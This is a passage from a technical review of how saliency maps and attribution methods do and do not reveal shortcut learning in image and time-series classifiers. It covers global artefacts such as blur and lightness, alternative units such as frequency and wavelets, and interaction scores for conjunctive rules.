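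For tags, the reliant network's map always resembled the ideal map more than it resembled the normal network's map. For blur, in all twelve combinations of task and method, the reliant network's map looked more like that of the normal network, which ignored the blur, than like the ideal map. Concept scores, tested as an alternative to maps, also did poorly with the blur.

Part of the gap between tag and blur probably comes from the similarity index. The ideal map for a blurred background is a large solid area, but gradient maps are grainy, so a map could have all its heat in the background and still score badly. The experiments on bird photographs did not have this problem because they measured the share of heat, which does not depend on texture, and blur was also the hardest artefact there.

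The paper's figures for blur are not entirely consistent. One appendix table on the hand X-rays gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur network, while another part of the appendix gives 0.13 to 0.21 for what appears to be the same comparison with the ideal map. The written conclusions match the lower figures. The size of the failure on blur is therefore less certain than its existence, which the bird experiments also support.

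Maps of clean images were of little use for discovering a shortcut. For the hand X-rays with the tag as the signal, Guided Backpropagation's maps for a network that relied on the tag and one that didn't had a similarity of 0.75. The other methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, but these lower scores don't show that the maps revealed the tag. A clean image has no tag to highlight, and two networks can produce different maps just because they were trained from different random starting points. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that an auditor has to suspect the signal beforehand, choose images that contain it, and compute the map for the class it goes with.

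### Heat on tags that a network ignores

The normal networks' maps also highlighted the tags. Adebayo and colleagues compared these networks' maps of tagged images with the ideal map for a network that relies on the tag. The similarity was 0.46 to 0.61 for hands, 0.41 to 0.63 for knees and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs, although adding the tag switched fewer than 10% of these networks' predictions to any class.

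On the dog pictures, the plain gradient matched the ideal tag map better for a normal network (0.76) than for one that relied on the tag (0.71). The other three methods scored the network that relied on the tag higher, but by no more than 0.07. So an auditor who saw the tag highlighted in the saliency map of a dog picture would learn very little about whether the network used it.

Clark and colleagues found the same thing for watermarks in the comparison networks they trained on cats and dogs. They argue that salience, the visual prominence of a feature in the test image, drives the maps much more than what the network has learned. To find out which kind of prominence matters, they repeated the experiment with the colour encoding reversed, so that 1 stood for dark and 0 for bright. The pictures looked the same, and the networks trained on them performed equally well. But the pale watermark,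 which had raised the heat before, now lowered it for a version of SHAP and for one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Integrated Gradients also reversed for the networks that had seen watermarks in training.

For these methods, "salience" seems to be largely the baseline effect. If the baseline is zero, a pale watermark is close to the baseline under the reversed encoding, so it fades from the map. Deconvolution (an older relative of Guided Backpropagation) and another variant of relevance propagation highlighted the watermark under both encodings, apparently because they respond to its sharp edges.

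### When the mask is the whole image

Both 2022 designs confined the blur to part of the picture, and the bird experiments did the same with the shifts in hue and brightness. Zhou and colleagues made this a formal requirement because their score only works if the signal leaves part of the image unchanged. If the signal changes every pixel, as the scanner's blur does, every map scores 100%. The score also separates good maps from bad ones less well as the altered region grows. When that region covers 40% of the image, random and perfect maps score 60 percentage points apart. At 90%, they are only 10 points apart, so a mediocre method gets a high score.

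Structural similarity does not solve the problem. For a map $x$ and an ideal map $y$, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ in a small window, the index is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. The ideal map for a whole-image signal is uniform, so $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_{xy}$ are zero, and the part of the formula that measures structure shrinks to $C_2/(\sigma_x^2 + C_2)$. This is largest when the map is flat. A plain bright square, drawn without consulting any network, would get a perfect score.

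Confining the signal also makes the test easier, because the edge of a hue stripe, or the ring where a sharp centre meets a blurred surround, is a local feature that a network can learn to detect and a map can highlight. Blur from a real scanner has no such boundary. The 2022 figures may therefore overstate how well the maps would do on a truly global property, and no version of the same score can measure by how much.

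### A planted change of lightness

Clark and colleagues avoided the need for a mask by checking which channels the saliency maps highlighted instead of which pixels. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and converted them from red, green and blue to hue, lightness and saturation. In one training set they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In a control set they darkened a quarter and lightened a quarter of each class, so that lightness predicted nothing, and in another they made no such changes. The shift affected the entire image, but only in the lightness channel.

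The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their area under the curve was 0.97 on images like those in training and 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the class. An informative map should therefore give the lightness channel a larger share of heat in these networks than in the controls.

The lightness channel's share of the attribution rose for lightened images and fell for darkened ones in all three groups of networks, including those that had never seen altered lightness in training. For methods that multiply by the input, the change in input values can explain this. Average lightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about ⅓ in darkened images and ⅔ in lightened ones, so in a linear model with a zero baseline, the lightness score doubles from darkened to lightened images although the weights are the same.

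Deconvolution was the exception. Its lightness share hardly changed in the control networks, but in the networks with the shortcut it rose for both darkened and lightened images. A correct method should behave this way, because both kinds of shift were evidence for those networks. The effect was small, and Deconvolution had shown no such advantage on the watermarks.

This experiment is the closest of these to the scanner-blur case, but two choices limit its conclusions. First, Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score. In the earlier randomisation tests on Inception v3, the signs held most of the information about the network, so signed lightness scores might have separated the groups better. Second, they used one standard convolutional architecture and the default settings of each method. Their results give strong reason not to treat an ordinary unsigned heatmap as evidence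 of a lightness shortcut, but weaker reason to doubt attribution in general.

### A detector that had learned file formats

Shortcuts that fill the whole image also arise by accident. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs on an online marketplace, where customers can use fake pictures to claim refunds. They had about 170,000 genuine review photographs and 17,000 synthetic ones. The hosting service had stored the genuine photographs as WebP files, while the synthetic images were JPEGs. Both formats leave faint compression traces across the whole image.

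The detector reached 0.9999 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.09 here. When the researchers converted the synthetic test images to WebP, the score dropped to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 under the same conversion, so the conversion had not destroyed the evidence of synthesis, and the new detector had mostly learned to tell WebP from JPEG.

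The first repair was to convert the synthetic training images to WebP as well. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on converted images, but it gave synthetic files in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being fake, because it had learned to recognise the researchers' conversion step.

Giving both classes the same final conversion worked much better. In a controlled comparison with three training runs per setting, this change alone raised the score on original files by 0.176. But traces of earlier processing remained, and a third of the images still crossed the decision threshold when the researchers varied the compression history.

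Kuturin and colleagues also tested saliency maps on two of the detectors. For each map, they blurred the highlighted regions in order of importance and compared the drop in the detector's score with the drop from blurring in a random order. On the detector from the first repair, none of the maps beat the random order. On the final detector, 12 of 17 beat it for photographs with a local AI edit, and 8 of 17 for fully synthetic images.

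| Map, final detector | Advantage over random, edited photographs | Advantage over random, fully synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE (averages many random masks, weighted by the output) | 0.177 | 0.106 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 |
| Best Grad-CAM variant | 0.025 (could be chance) | 0.015 (could be chance) |

They attribute the difference between the detectors to saturation. The detector from the first repair called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and when an output is nearly constant, no region can change it much. This is plausible, but the final detector also depended less on compression traces, so the detectors differ in more than saturation. If the evidence is spread evenly over the frame, blurring any region removes about as much of it as blurring any other, and no map can beat a random order even when the output is not saturated.

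The weaker results on fully synthetic images fit this second explanation, since those images have no edited region to locate, but there were only 60 of them. The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Replacing regions with the average colour instead of a blur turned one family's advantage on the earlier detector into a disadvantage.

Converting the files and scoring them again originally exposed the shortcut. A heatmap cannot show that a file was a JPEG, and even a map that passes the blurring test shows only that some regions matter more than others.

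### Pooling maps over a whole dataset

A shortcut too faint to see in one heatmap may show up in the average of a thousand heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle in a method called OSCAR, designed for cases where people cannot see the cue. For instance, a network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray and may use it as a shortcut for the diagnosis.

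The auditor trains two extra networks. One predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex, and the other predicts the diagnosis from training data in which the attribute is balanced. For each network, OSCAR divides every heatmap into blocks, ranks the blocks by their average heat, and takes each block's median rank over all test images. This gives one ranking of blocks per network. OSCAR then subtracts from the audited network's ranking, and from the attribute network's, whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict. The correlation between the two remainders, $e_{\text{audited}}$ and $e_{\text{attribute}}$, is the evidence for a shortcut:

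$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\bigl(e_{\text{audited}},\; e_{\text{attribute}}\bigr)$$

This comparison addresses the false-alarm problem, because heat that a prominent feature attracts in every network drops out.

Achara and colleagues did not add blurs or hue shifts to the images. They chose the training images so that hair colour went with gender in face photographs, fluid around the lungs with sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease with sex in brain scans. For the faces and chest X-rays, each matching group had 4,975 images and each mismatched group had 25. With a ResNet-50, the correlations were between 0.89 and 0.97 for all three tasks. They fell as the researchers added mismatched images, as a measure of shortcut reliance should.

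The correlation went from strongly positive to negative on the faces, but only declined towards zero on the chest X-rays. The researchers attribute this to the difference between a localised cue, such as facial features, and a diffuse one, such as the shadow of breast tissue. This is a conjecture, because nobody knew the correct region in advance.

Pooling by position assumes that the images are aligned, so that each block holds the same body part in every image. It also needs a signal that favours some blocks over others. If a network relies on overall lightness, no block should rank above any other, so the median ranks bunch around the middle and the correlation has no pattern to detect. A low correlation could therefore mean that there is no shortcut or that the shortcut isn't tied to a location.

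Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, relaxed the assumption that one map fits the whole dataset by keeping a separate contribution map for each image and sorting the images into eight recurring spatial patterns. They tested ResNets and patch-based vision transformers, as the OSCAR study had, and added three shortcuts: land or water behind a bird, the group of hospitals that supplied a microscope slide, and the archive that a skin photograph came from. The patterns helped to find the networks' errors. In nearly every setting, the 20% of images that the method rated riskiest contained far more than 20% of the errors.

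The hospital shortcut is the most like a scanner's blur. Transformers trained on slides where the hospital group mostly predicted the tumour label had a 32-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups. Balanced training reduced the gap to 11 points, so the networks had relied on something that differed between hospitals. The maps were mostly diffuse for both this shortcut and the tumour evidence.

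To check whether the highlighted regions mattered, Achara and colleagues masked the 32 cells of a 16 by 16 grid that contributed most to the shortcut. If a network relies on a cue in one place, this should narrow the gap between subgroups. On the hospital slides, the gap widened. The researchers suspect that the shortcut and the tumour evidence overlap too much to mask one without the other, and add that masking creates unnatural images. Masking 32 of 256 cells also removes only an eighth of a signal spread evenly over the slide, so the network can still identify the hospital from the rest.

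## Signals that are local in frequency, colour channel or shape

Whether a signal is spread out depends on the units that describe it. A hum fills a whole recording but consists of one frequency, and a colour cast changes every pixel but may change only one of the three channel averages. Attribution methods can score any set of numbers that determines the input, so an analyst can keep the trained network, describe the same image or recording in other units, and score those. If the signal occupies only a few of the new units, the high scores should fall on them.

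### Two sine waves

In one example, each recording has $N = 100$ time steps. Recordings in class A contain a wave with 5 full cycles, and those in class B contain a wave with 8. Because each wave starts at a random point in its cycle, no single time step helps to tell the classes apart.

The Fourier transform rewrites a recording as a sum of waves. Its coefficient for the wave with $k$ cycles is

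$$X_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{t} x_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/N}$$

and $|X_k|^2$ measures how strong that wave is. For a pure wave of height 1, it equals $N/4 = 25$ at the wave's own frequency and zero at the others. (Each frequency also has a mirror-image coefficient with the same information, and this example counts the two as one.) The whole difference between the classes now sits in two coefficients, and a simple classifier can compare them:

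$$f(x) = \frac{4}{N}\bigl(|X_8|^2 - |X_5|^2\bigr)$$

The model outputs 1 for class B and −1 for class A. On a class B recording, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives time step $t$ the score $(2/N)\,x_t^2$. These scores rise and fall along the whole recording, and no step gets more than 2% of the total. Occlusion also reveals little, because setting the most influential time step to zero only lowers the output from 1 to 0.96, while setting the coefficient for 8 cycles to zero lowers the output to 0.

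The map over time contains no error, but it fits other classifiers equally well. A loudness detector, $g(x) = (2/N)\sum_t x_t^2$, gets exactly the same score at every time step of this recording. The two can be told apart by adding a second wave of the same height with 12 cycles, such as a hum that occurs in both classes:

| Integrated Gradients score | 5 cycles | 8 cycles | 12 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
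| Frequency detector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loudness detector | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both maps still cover the whole recording when plotted over time, but the frequency scores show that only the loudness detector responds to the hum. Without the hum, the frequency scores would be identical too, because the recording would contain only the 8-cycle wave. The right units reveal a difference between the two models only if the input contains something they respond to differently.

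### Moving an attribution into new units

Scoring frequencies doesn't require a network trained on frequencies. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, describe a general procedure for time series. Let $M$ be the trained model and $F$ any transform with an inverse. The analyst computes $z = F(x)$ and builds a new model that undoes the transform before calling the old one:

$$M'(z) = M\bigl(F^{-1}(z)\bigr)$$

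$M'$ takes the new units as input and always gives the same output as $M$, so an ordinary attribution method applied to $M'$ scores those units. Gradient methods also need an inverse that is differentiable almost everywhere. Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, so the usual formulas need care. *Time Series Saliency Maps* extends Integrated Gradients to complex inputs and keeps completeness.

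Besides the Fourier transform, Rezaei and Liu propose several others, including one that replaces each value with its difference from the previous value, so flat stretches become zeros. They tested it on synthetic series that wander over a wide range and contain a small class-specific pattern. Occlusion located the pattern when applied to the differences but failed completely on the original values.

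Another transform splits a series into components, such as a slow trend and a repeating cycle, which add up to the original. Because the inverse is a plain sum, a gradient method treats all the components alike. To correct for this, Rezaei and Liu remove each component in turn, measure how much the model's confidence drops, and multiply that component's scores by the drop. With a ResNet that classified their synthetic series perfectly, the corrected scores singled out the component that contained the planted zigzag. The map on the original series had marked the right location, but the trend and cycles had hidden the zigzag's shape.

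### Classes that differ in frequency, phase or amplitude

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, ran planted-signal tests on a larger set of simulated time series. Most series were sums of one or ten sine waves plus noise. In six experiments the two classes differed in a latent property, meaning a setting of the process that generated the series. This was the strongest wave's frequency, amplitude or phase (where in its cycle it starts). All other settings came from the same distributions for both classes, so high accuracy implies that a network relied on the planted property. In four other experiments the label depended on a shapelet, a short characteristic stretch covering a fifth of the series.

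*Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, also gave trend as an example of a latent pattern, but the later simulations varied only frequency, phase and amplitude.

They trained six classifiers, including convolutional networks and LSTMs, which read a series step by step and carry a memory forward. The accuracies below are from *What about the Latent Space?*, rounded to whole percentages:

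| Classifier | Shapelet | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85% | 97% | 52% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 62% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 74% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| LSTM with attention over its inputs | 93% | 94% | 95% | 100% |

The plain LSTM never learned the phase task, so its maps for that task can't be used to judge any method. Nearly all the other networks learned the latent properties at least as well as the shapelets. Schröder and colleagues then applied Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the input. They compared the maps by eye and with numerical scores. The maps could show where a shapelet was when the label depended on it, but they were uninterpretable when the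 label depended on a latent property.

The sine-wave example suggests that much of this failure comes from the units being scored. Even a perfect method would highlight the whole series without showing whether frequency, phase or amplitude mattered. Schröder and colleagues also suggest new units as a remedy, and name Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT as candidates for redesign. If an analyst already knows which latent properties matter, they recommend computing these before the network and scoring them directly. That requires a new network, while the inverse-transform procedure explains the existing one.

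### Why one feature cannot be sharp in both time and frequency

A pattern that is short in time needs many frequencies to describe it, and a single frequency fills all of time. For a series of $N$ steps with $N_t$ nonzero values and $N_f$ nonzero Fourier coefficients, the uncertainty principle that Donoho and Stark proved in 1989 states that

$$N_t\,N_f \ge N$$

A single spike in a series of 100 steps has 100 nonzero Fourier coefficients. Spikes at every tenth step have 10 nonzero values and 10 nonzero coefficients, which meets the limit exactly.

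Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, apply this limit to saliency maps. They use the inverse-transform procedure to compute one map over time and another over frequency. If both maps are too sharp to satisfy the limit, they cannot be two views of one pattern. The paper concludes that the user then needs to see both.

Real maps are almost never exactly zero anywhere, so the researchers use a tolerant version. They scale each map so that its squared scores add up to 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the square root of the share that falls outside the chosen steps or frequencies:

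$$N_t\,N_f \ge N\bigl(1-(\epsilon_t+\epsilon_f)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose a series has 500 steps, and 20 of them hold 96% of the squared heat, so $\epsilon_t = 0.2$. If the frequency map is equally concentrated, the right-hand side is 180, and the map must cover at least 9 coefficients. A map with 96% of its squared heat on 2 coefficients breaks the limit, because 20 × 2 = 40 is less than 180.

To test whether violations correspond to two separate features, Rezaei and colleagues planted two signals for each class, a shapelet of 20 steps and a dominant frequency. Half of the training series contained only the shapelet and the other half only the frequency, so an accurate network had to learn both. They also added decoy shapelets and a decoy frequency that did not depend on the class. The test series contained the shapelet, the frequency or both. The table gives the share of class 0 test series on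 which the maps broke the limit, for two convolutional networks.

| Network and planted signals | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, both | 76% | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| ResNet, shapelet only | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| ResNet, frequency only | 2% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| InceptionTime, both | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InceptionTime, shapelet only | 42% | 4% | 20% | 0% |

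DeepLIFT on the ResNet behaved as hoped for class 0, but for class 1 it never broke the limit, even when both signals were present. With occlusion, the ResNet's maps broke the limit more often on series with one signal than on series with both. The maps from three other networks rarely broke it on series with both signals. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the networks, which responded much more strongly to the frequency than to the shapelet, so even the maps over time showed mainly the wave.

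In the 42% for InceptionTime on shapelet-only series, DeepLIFT was marked wrong for highlighting the decoy frequency, but the network did respond to such frequencies when the researchers fed it single waves. A convolutional filter can respond about as strongly to a weak fast wave as to a strong slow one, so a wave that carries no class information can still trigger a class. The map therefore correctly showed what affected the network, and the experimenters' ground truth was wrong to treat the decoy as irrelevant.

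LIME broke the limit on most series of every kind because it keeps only a few features, regardless of the units. In one example, averaging LIME over 100 random seeds restored the full wave over time and removed the false frequencies.

The plain gradient never broke the uncertainty limit. Rezaei and colleagues suspect this is because it uses no baseline, but the chain rule gives a stricter reason. With the Fourier transform scaled as above, the gradient with respect to the coefficients is the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the time samples. The two maps are therefore a Fourier pair, and the uncertainty principle applies to them directly. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input lose this property.

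Because of that multiplication, breaking the limit is also weaker evidence that a model uses two features. Suppose a forecaster repeats the last value of a series that has a strong daily cycle. Over time, Integrated Gradients puts all the heat on the last step. Over frequency, it puts nearly all of it on the daily cycle, because the cycle supplies most of the last value. Both maps are sharp enough that together they break the limit, although the model uses only one value. Rezaei and colleagues found this pair of maps for networks that forecast pedestrian counts and temperatures, and inferred that the networks used both the last step and the cycle. The networks may have used both, but the maps would look the same if they had used only the last step. Changing the last value while leaving the cycle intact, and then changing the cycle while leaving the last value intact, would distinguish the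 two cases.

In another of their datasets, frequency units did suggest a shortcut that the map over time had missed. The task was to tell adults from newborns using heart and breathing recordings. The usual step of shifting each recording to a mean of zero had been skipped, and the two groups had considerably different means. The map over time highlighted a short irregular stretch, while the frequency map highlighted the coefficient for zero cycles, which is the mean. A difference in means is the time-series counterpart of a planted change in brightness.

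### Wavelets keep both scale and place

A Fourier coefficient describes a wave that fills the whole input, so a score for a frequency doesn't show where in the input the signal is. To keep some of that information, Rezaei and Liu apply the transform to short windows of a recording, which gives a score for each frequency in each window. On recordings of spoken digits, these scores were more focused on the part that contained speech than were scores over time.

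Wavelets are a related set of units that also suit images, and they describe an input by its differences at several scales. For example, a row of four grey values, 4, 2, 5, 5, has a mean of 4. The left half averages 3 and the right half 5, and half of that difference, left minus right, is −1. Half the difference within the left pair is 1, and within the right pair it is 0. The numbers 4, −1, 1, 0 determine the row completely, so an analyst can put the inverse step in front of any image classifier and score the four numbers. If blur replaces each half of the row with its average, the row becomes 3, 3, 5, 5 and the numbers become 4, −1, 0, 0, so only the finest scale changes.

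A scan 256 pixels wide has eight such scales. If a network detects a scanner's blur, its wavelet scores should cover every position but fall mostly on the finest scales. Summing them over all positions gives one total per scale, and the blur would show up in one or two of these totals. A hospital stamp would still be identifiable by its position.

A zero baseline remains a problem for a blurry scan. The scan has hardly any fine detail, so its fine-scale values are already close to zero and get almost no score. The analyst would have to compare it with a sharp scan instead.

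### Colour channels and extracted shapes

Spectral-Spatial Interpretation, a method by Ma and colleagues, scores each channel at each place in an image. It works with a trained model and images with any number of channels, such as the 13 bands of a satellite picture. It divides the image into a grid of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 cells. At each cell, it replaces different subsets of the channels with a baseline value, leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and uses the Shapley value to divide the effect on the model's output among the channels.

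The channel scores at one cell add up exactly to the drop in output from covering that cell, so, like occlusion, the method does poorly on evidence that fills the image. Adding up each channel's scores over the grid can still reveal an even colour cast, but if the network needs the cast on only half of the image, every score is zero. Ma and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee both that the scores at each cell add up to the effect of covering it and that all scores together add up to the prediction.

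They tested the method on bird photographs, satellite land-cover images and satellite images of burn scars. When they removed cell-and-channel pairs in order of score, the output fell faster than with Integrated Gradients, two versions of SHAP or RISE. For land cover, the area under the curve was 0.140, against 0.208 for the best competitor (lower is better). Their area rose to 0.168 when they forced the scores to be one heatmap multiplied by one list of channel weights. The importance of a channel therefore differs from place to place, which a heatmap and a separate ranking of channels cannot represent.

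Two other tests are less informative about the network. One compared the top-ranked channels with the bands that physics links to vegetation or burning. If the network had learned a shortcut, an accurate map would fail this test. The other measured how well the maps located annotated burn scars, but the output being explained was already an average over the annotated area, which helped every method find it. Ma and colleagues could easily have planted a signal in a known channel, but they did not do so in the main experiments.

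MorphoSHAP, from Prabhakaran and colleagues, assigns scores to shapes. It finds connected regions that are brighter or darker than a given grey level, fills their holes, and discards any region that overlaps too much with one it has already kept. It labels each region with one of eight sizes and a geometric type, such as circle, rectangle or elongated. Then it estimates a Shapley value for each region, replacing missing regions with mid-grey. The output lists each region's label and score, for example an elongated region covering 30% to 40% of the image with a score of +0.41. The labels mean the same thing in every image, so the researchers can also pool the entries over a class.

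The labels make the explanation sound more specific than the computation behind it. The score measures the effect of replacing a region's pixels with grey, which removes the region's colour and texture along with its outline. The explanation for the red detector could therefore list a large rectangle first when the photograph shows a red barn, and the explanation for the sharpness detector could list the shape of a horse. To test whether the geometry matters, the experimenter would have to change the outline and keep the colour and texture. Channel scores have less of this problem, because replacing the red channel at a cell tests the red channel itself.

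Prabhakaran and colleagues evaluated MorphoSHAP on five datasets by restoring or deleting regions in order of score. When restoring regions, where a higher area under the curve is better, MorphoSHAP reached 0.876 on ImageNet, against 0.847 for the best competitor, and 0.885 on satellite images, against 0.683. But they built MorphoSHAP's curves by adding whole shapes and each other method's by adding that method's own units, so the gap partly reflects the size and form of the pieces.

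One of the five datasets shows birds against land or water, and this background is a known shortcut. The researchers used the dataset for the same two curves and did not check whether the shape list exposes the background. The pooled results also need care, because the appendix gives rectangles a 46.2% share for street signs while the accompanying table gives 10%. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a network relies on fine texture.

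### Choosing the units

New units help when the signal is compact in them, but an analyst who does not know the signal cannot know which units those are. Rezaei and Liu suggest computing the map in several units and showing the sparsest, on the premise that a sparser explanation is easier to understand and more likely to reveal what the signal is. The choice then depends on how sparsity is measured. For one recording of electricity use, the frequency map was sparser than the time map by Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of scores is (3.35 against 3.50, where lower is sparser). By Rezaei and Liu's own measure, the time map was sparser (0.80 against 0.40, where higher is sparser). Sparsity is also a poor guide for LIME, whose maps are sparse in any units.

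An analyst can also discard the evidence of a shortcut. Another of Rezaei and Liu's transforms shifts each series so that its lowest value is zero and stores the original minimum as one extra number. They ignore that number's attribution score because changing the number changes the whole series, so most methods give it a very large attribution. But if a network relies on the overall level of a recording, as the one for adults and newborns may have done, the shortcut would appear in that score.

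An analyst who suspects particular signals can test the attribution units beforehand, much as Zhou and colleagues recommended testing the methods. For scanner blur, the analyst can train a network on planted blur and check whether the attribution is concentrated in the finest wavelet scales. One wavelet map covers every scale and position at once, which is an advantage over changing the images directly. But an analyst who already suspects blur can instead soften the sharp scans, run the network again and see whether the predictions change, which requires neither a baseline nor a choice of attribution method.

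## Conjunctions: why separate scores cannot show them

The marks in a conjunction have definite places, unlike blur or a colour cast. A saliency map can highlight all of them correctly, but it does not show the rule that joins them.

### Four rules for two marks

The X-ray classifier described earlier counts a hospital stamp as evidence of cancer only if a side marker is also present. Let feature 1 be the stamp and feature 2 the marker, and let $v$ be the network's output when only the listed features are present. The baseline image has neither mark, and the network's output for it is zero.

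The table compares this rule (AND) with three others that a network could have learned. Under OR, either mark is enough for an output of 1. Under the half-sum $(x_1+x_2)/2$, each mark adds 0.5 to the output. Under XOR, the output is 1 if exactly one mark is present. The last two columns apply to an image with both marks.

| Rule | $v(\text{none})$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(1,2)$ | Shapley values | Interaction score |
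|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| Half-sum | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −2 |

The Shapley value averages each mark's contribution over the two orders in which the marks can enter the image. Under AND, the second mark to enter raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each mark is second in one of the two orders, so each scores ½. Under OR, the first mark gets all the credit, so each again scores ½. Under the half-sum, each mark adds ½ in either order. Under XOR, the first mark adds 1 and the second takes 1 away, so each averages 0.

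For the first three rules, the heatmap shows the same two equally bright marks. A reader will probably take them for independent evidence, as in the half-sum. That reading is wrong for AND, where removing the stamp removes the entire prediction, and for OR, where removing it changes nothing. An engineer who crops out the stamps would disable the shortcut in the AND network, but the OR network would still rely on the marker. XOR gives a blank map, which suggests that the network ignores both marks, although removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

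Dividing the credit differently would not help. All four rules treat the two marks alike, so a method that also treats the marks alike must give them equal scores. Completeness then fixes the sum of the scores at 1 for the first three rules and 0 for XOR.

The interaction score does separate the rules:

$$I_{12} = v(1,2) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\text{none})$$

The interaction between the stamp and the marker is the effect of adding the stamp when the marker is present, $v(1,2)-v(2)$, minus the effect of adding it when the marker is absent, $v(1)-v(\text{none})$. This gives 1 − 0 = +1 for AND, 0 − 1 = −1 for OR, ½ − ½ = 0 for the half-sum, and −1 − 1 = −2 for XOR. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, also found that scores for pairs help tell logic gates apart.

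The interaction score depends on which output the analyst chooses. Suppose a network's raw score for cancer is −6 without either mark, and each mark adds 4. The raw score is −2 with either mark alone and 2 with both, so the interaction is 2 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 0. Converted to probabilities, the same outputs are 0.2% with neither mark, 11.9% with either alone and 88.1% with both, and the interaction is +0.64. A network that only adds up its evidence can therefore look much like an AND when the interaction is measured on probabilities.

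If $k$ features count only together, the last one added gets all the credit. Each feature is last in $1/k$ of the orders, so each scores $1/k$. Each would also score $1/k$ under OR or a plain average. If a network needs every pixel of a 400-pixel stamp and a 100-pixel marker, each pixel scores 1/500. The stamp then gets 80% of the heat and the marker 20%, although removing either has the same effect.

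### Gradients and occlusion on the same rules

To have gradients, the rules must also be defined for inputs between 0 and 1. Their simplest continuous versions are $x_1x_2$ for AND, $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ for OR and $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ for XOR. With both marks present, the gradient for each mark is 1 for AND, 0 for OR, ½ for the half-sum and −1 for XOR. Occlusion, which covers one mark at a time, gives the same numbers.

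These scores differ between all four rules, but most displays hide the differences. OR produces a blank map, AND looks the same as the half-sum after rescaling, and so does XOR if the display also drops the signs.

With only two features, the interaction $I_{12}$ equals the sum of the occlusion scores minus the total change in output from the baseline. This is 2 − 1 = +1 for AND and 0 − 1 = −1 for OR. With thousands of pixels, the same difference combines all the interactions, and positive and negative ones can cancel.

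Gradients also depend on what the network does between its usual inputs. A network that computes AND can be flat around each of the four possible inputs and change steeply in between, so that its gradient at (1, 1) is zero. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a network of this kind for XOR. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline crosses the steep part, but it raises both features together, so each gets half of the change in output if the network treats them alike. XOR gives the same output when both features are off and when both are on, so the scores for that network were identical in the two cases.

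### A mark that decides which evidence counts

Comparing maps across images can reveal a rule that no single map shows. On an image with both marks, the stamp scores ½ under AND, OR and the half-sum. On an image with the stamp alone, it scores 0 under AND, 1 under OR and ½ under the half-sum.

A longer conditional rule shows how misleading a single map can be. Suppose the network uses the stamp if the side marker is present and looks for a lesion if it is absent. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the output is

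$$f = \text{marker}\times\text{stamp} + (1-\text{marker})\times\text{lesion}$$

The Shapley values with a zero baseline are:

| Present in the image | Output | Marker | Stamp | Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, stamp, lesion | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Marker, stamp | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Marker, lesion | 0 | −½ | 0 | ½ |
| Stamp, lesion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first image, removing the stamp changes the output to 0, while removing the lesion or the marker leaves it at 1. But the lesion gets as much heat as the stamp, and the marker gets none. A radiologist would see half of the heat on the lesion and might find that reassuring. An analyst can see the marker's role only by comparing the first image with the last. Adding the marker moves half of the lesion's score to the stamp.

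Interaction scores don't fully resolve conditional rules either. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) points out that an OR with both inputs on and an AND with one input off have the same pairwise interaction value. Suppose the baseline averages over data in which each input is independently on half the time. For the OR, $v(\text{none})$ is ¾ and the other three values are 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + ¾ = −¼. For the AND with only the first input on, $v(\text{none})$ is ¼, $v(1)$ is ½, and $v(2)$ and $v(1,2)$ are 0, so the interaction is 0 − ½ − 0 + ¼ = −¼. The values are equal even though the second input makes the first unnecessary in the OR and switches it off in the AND.

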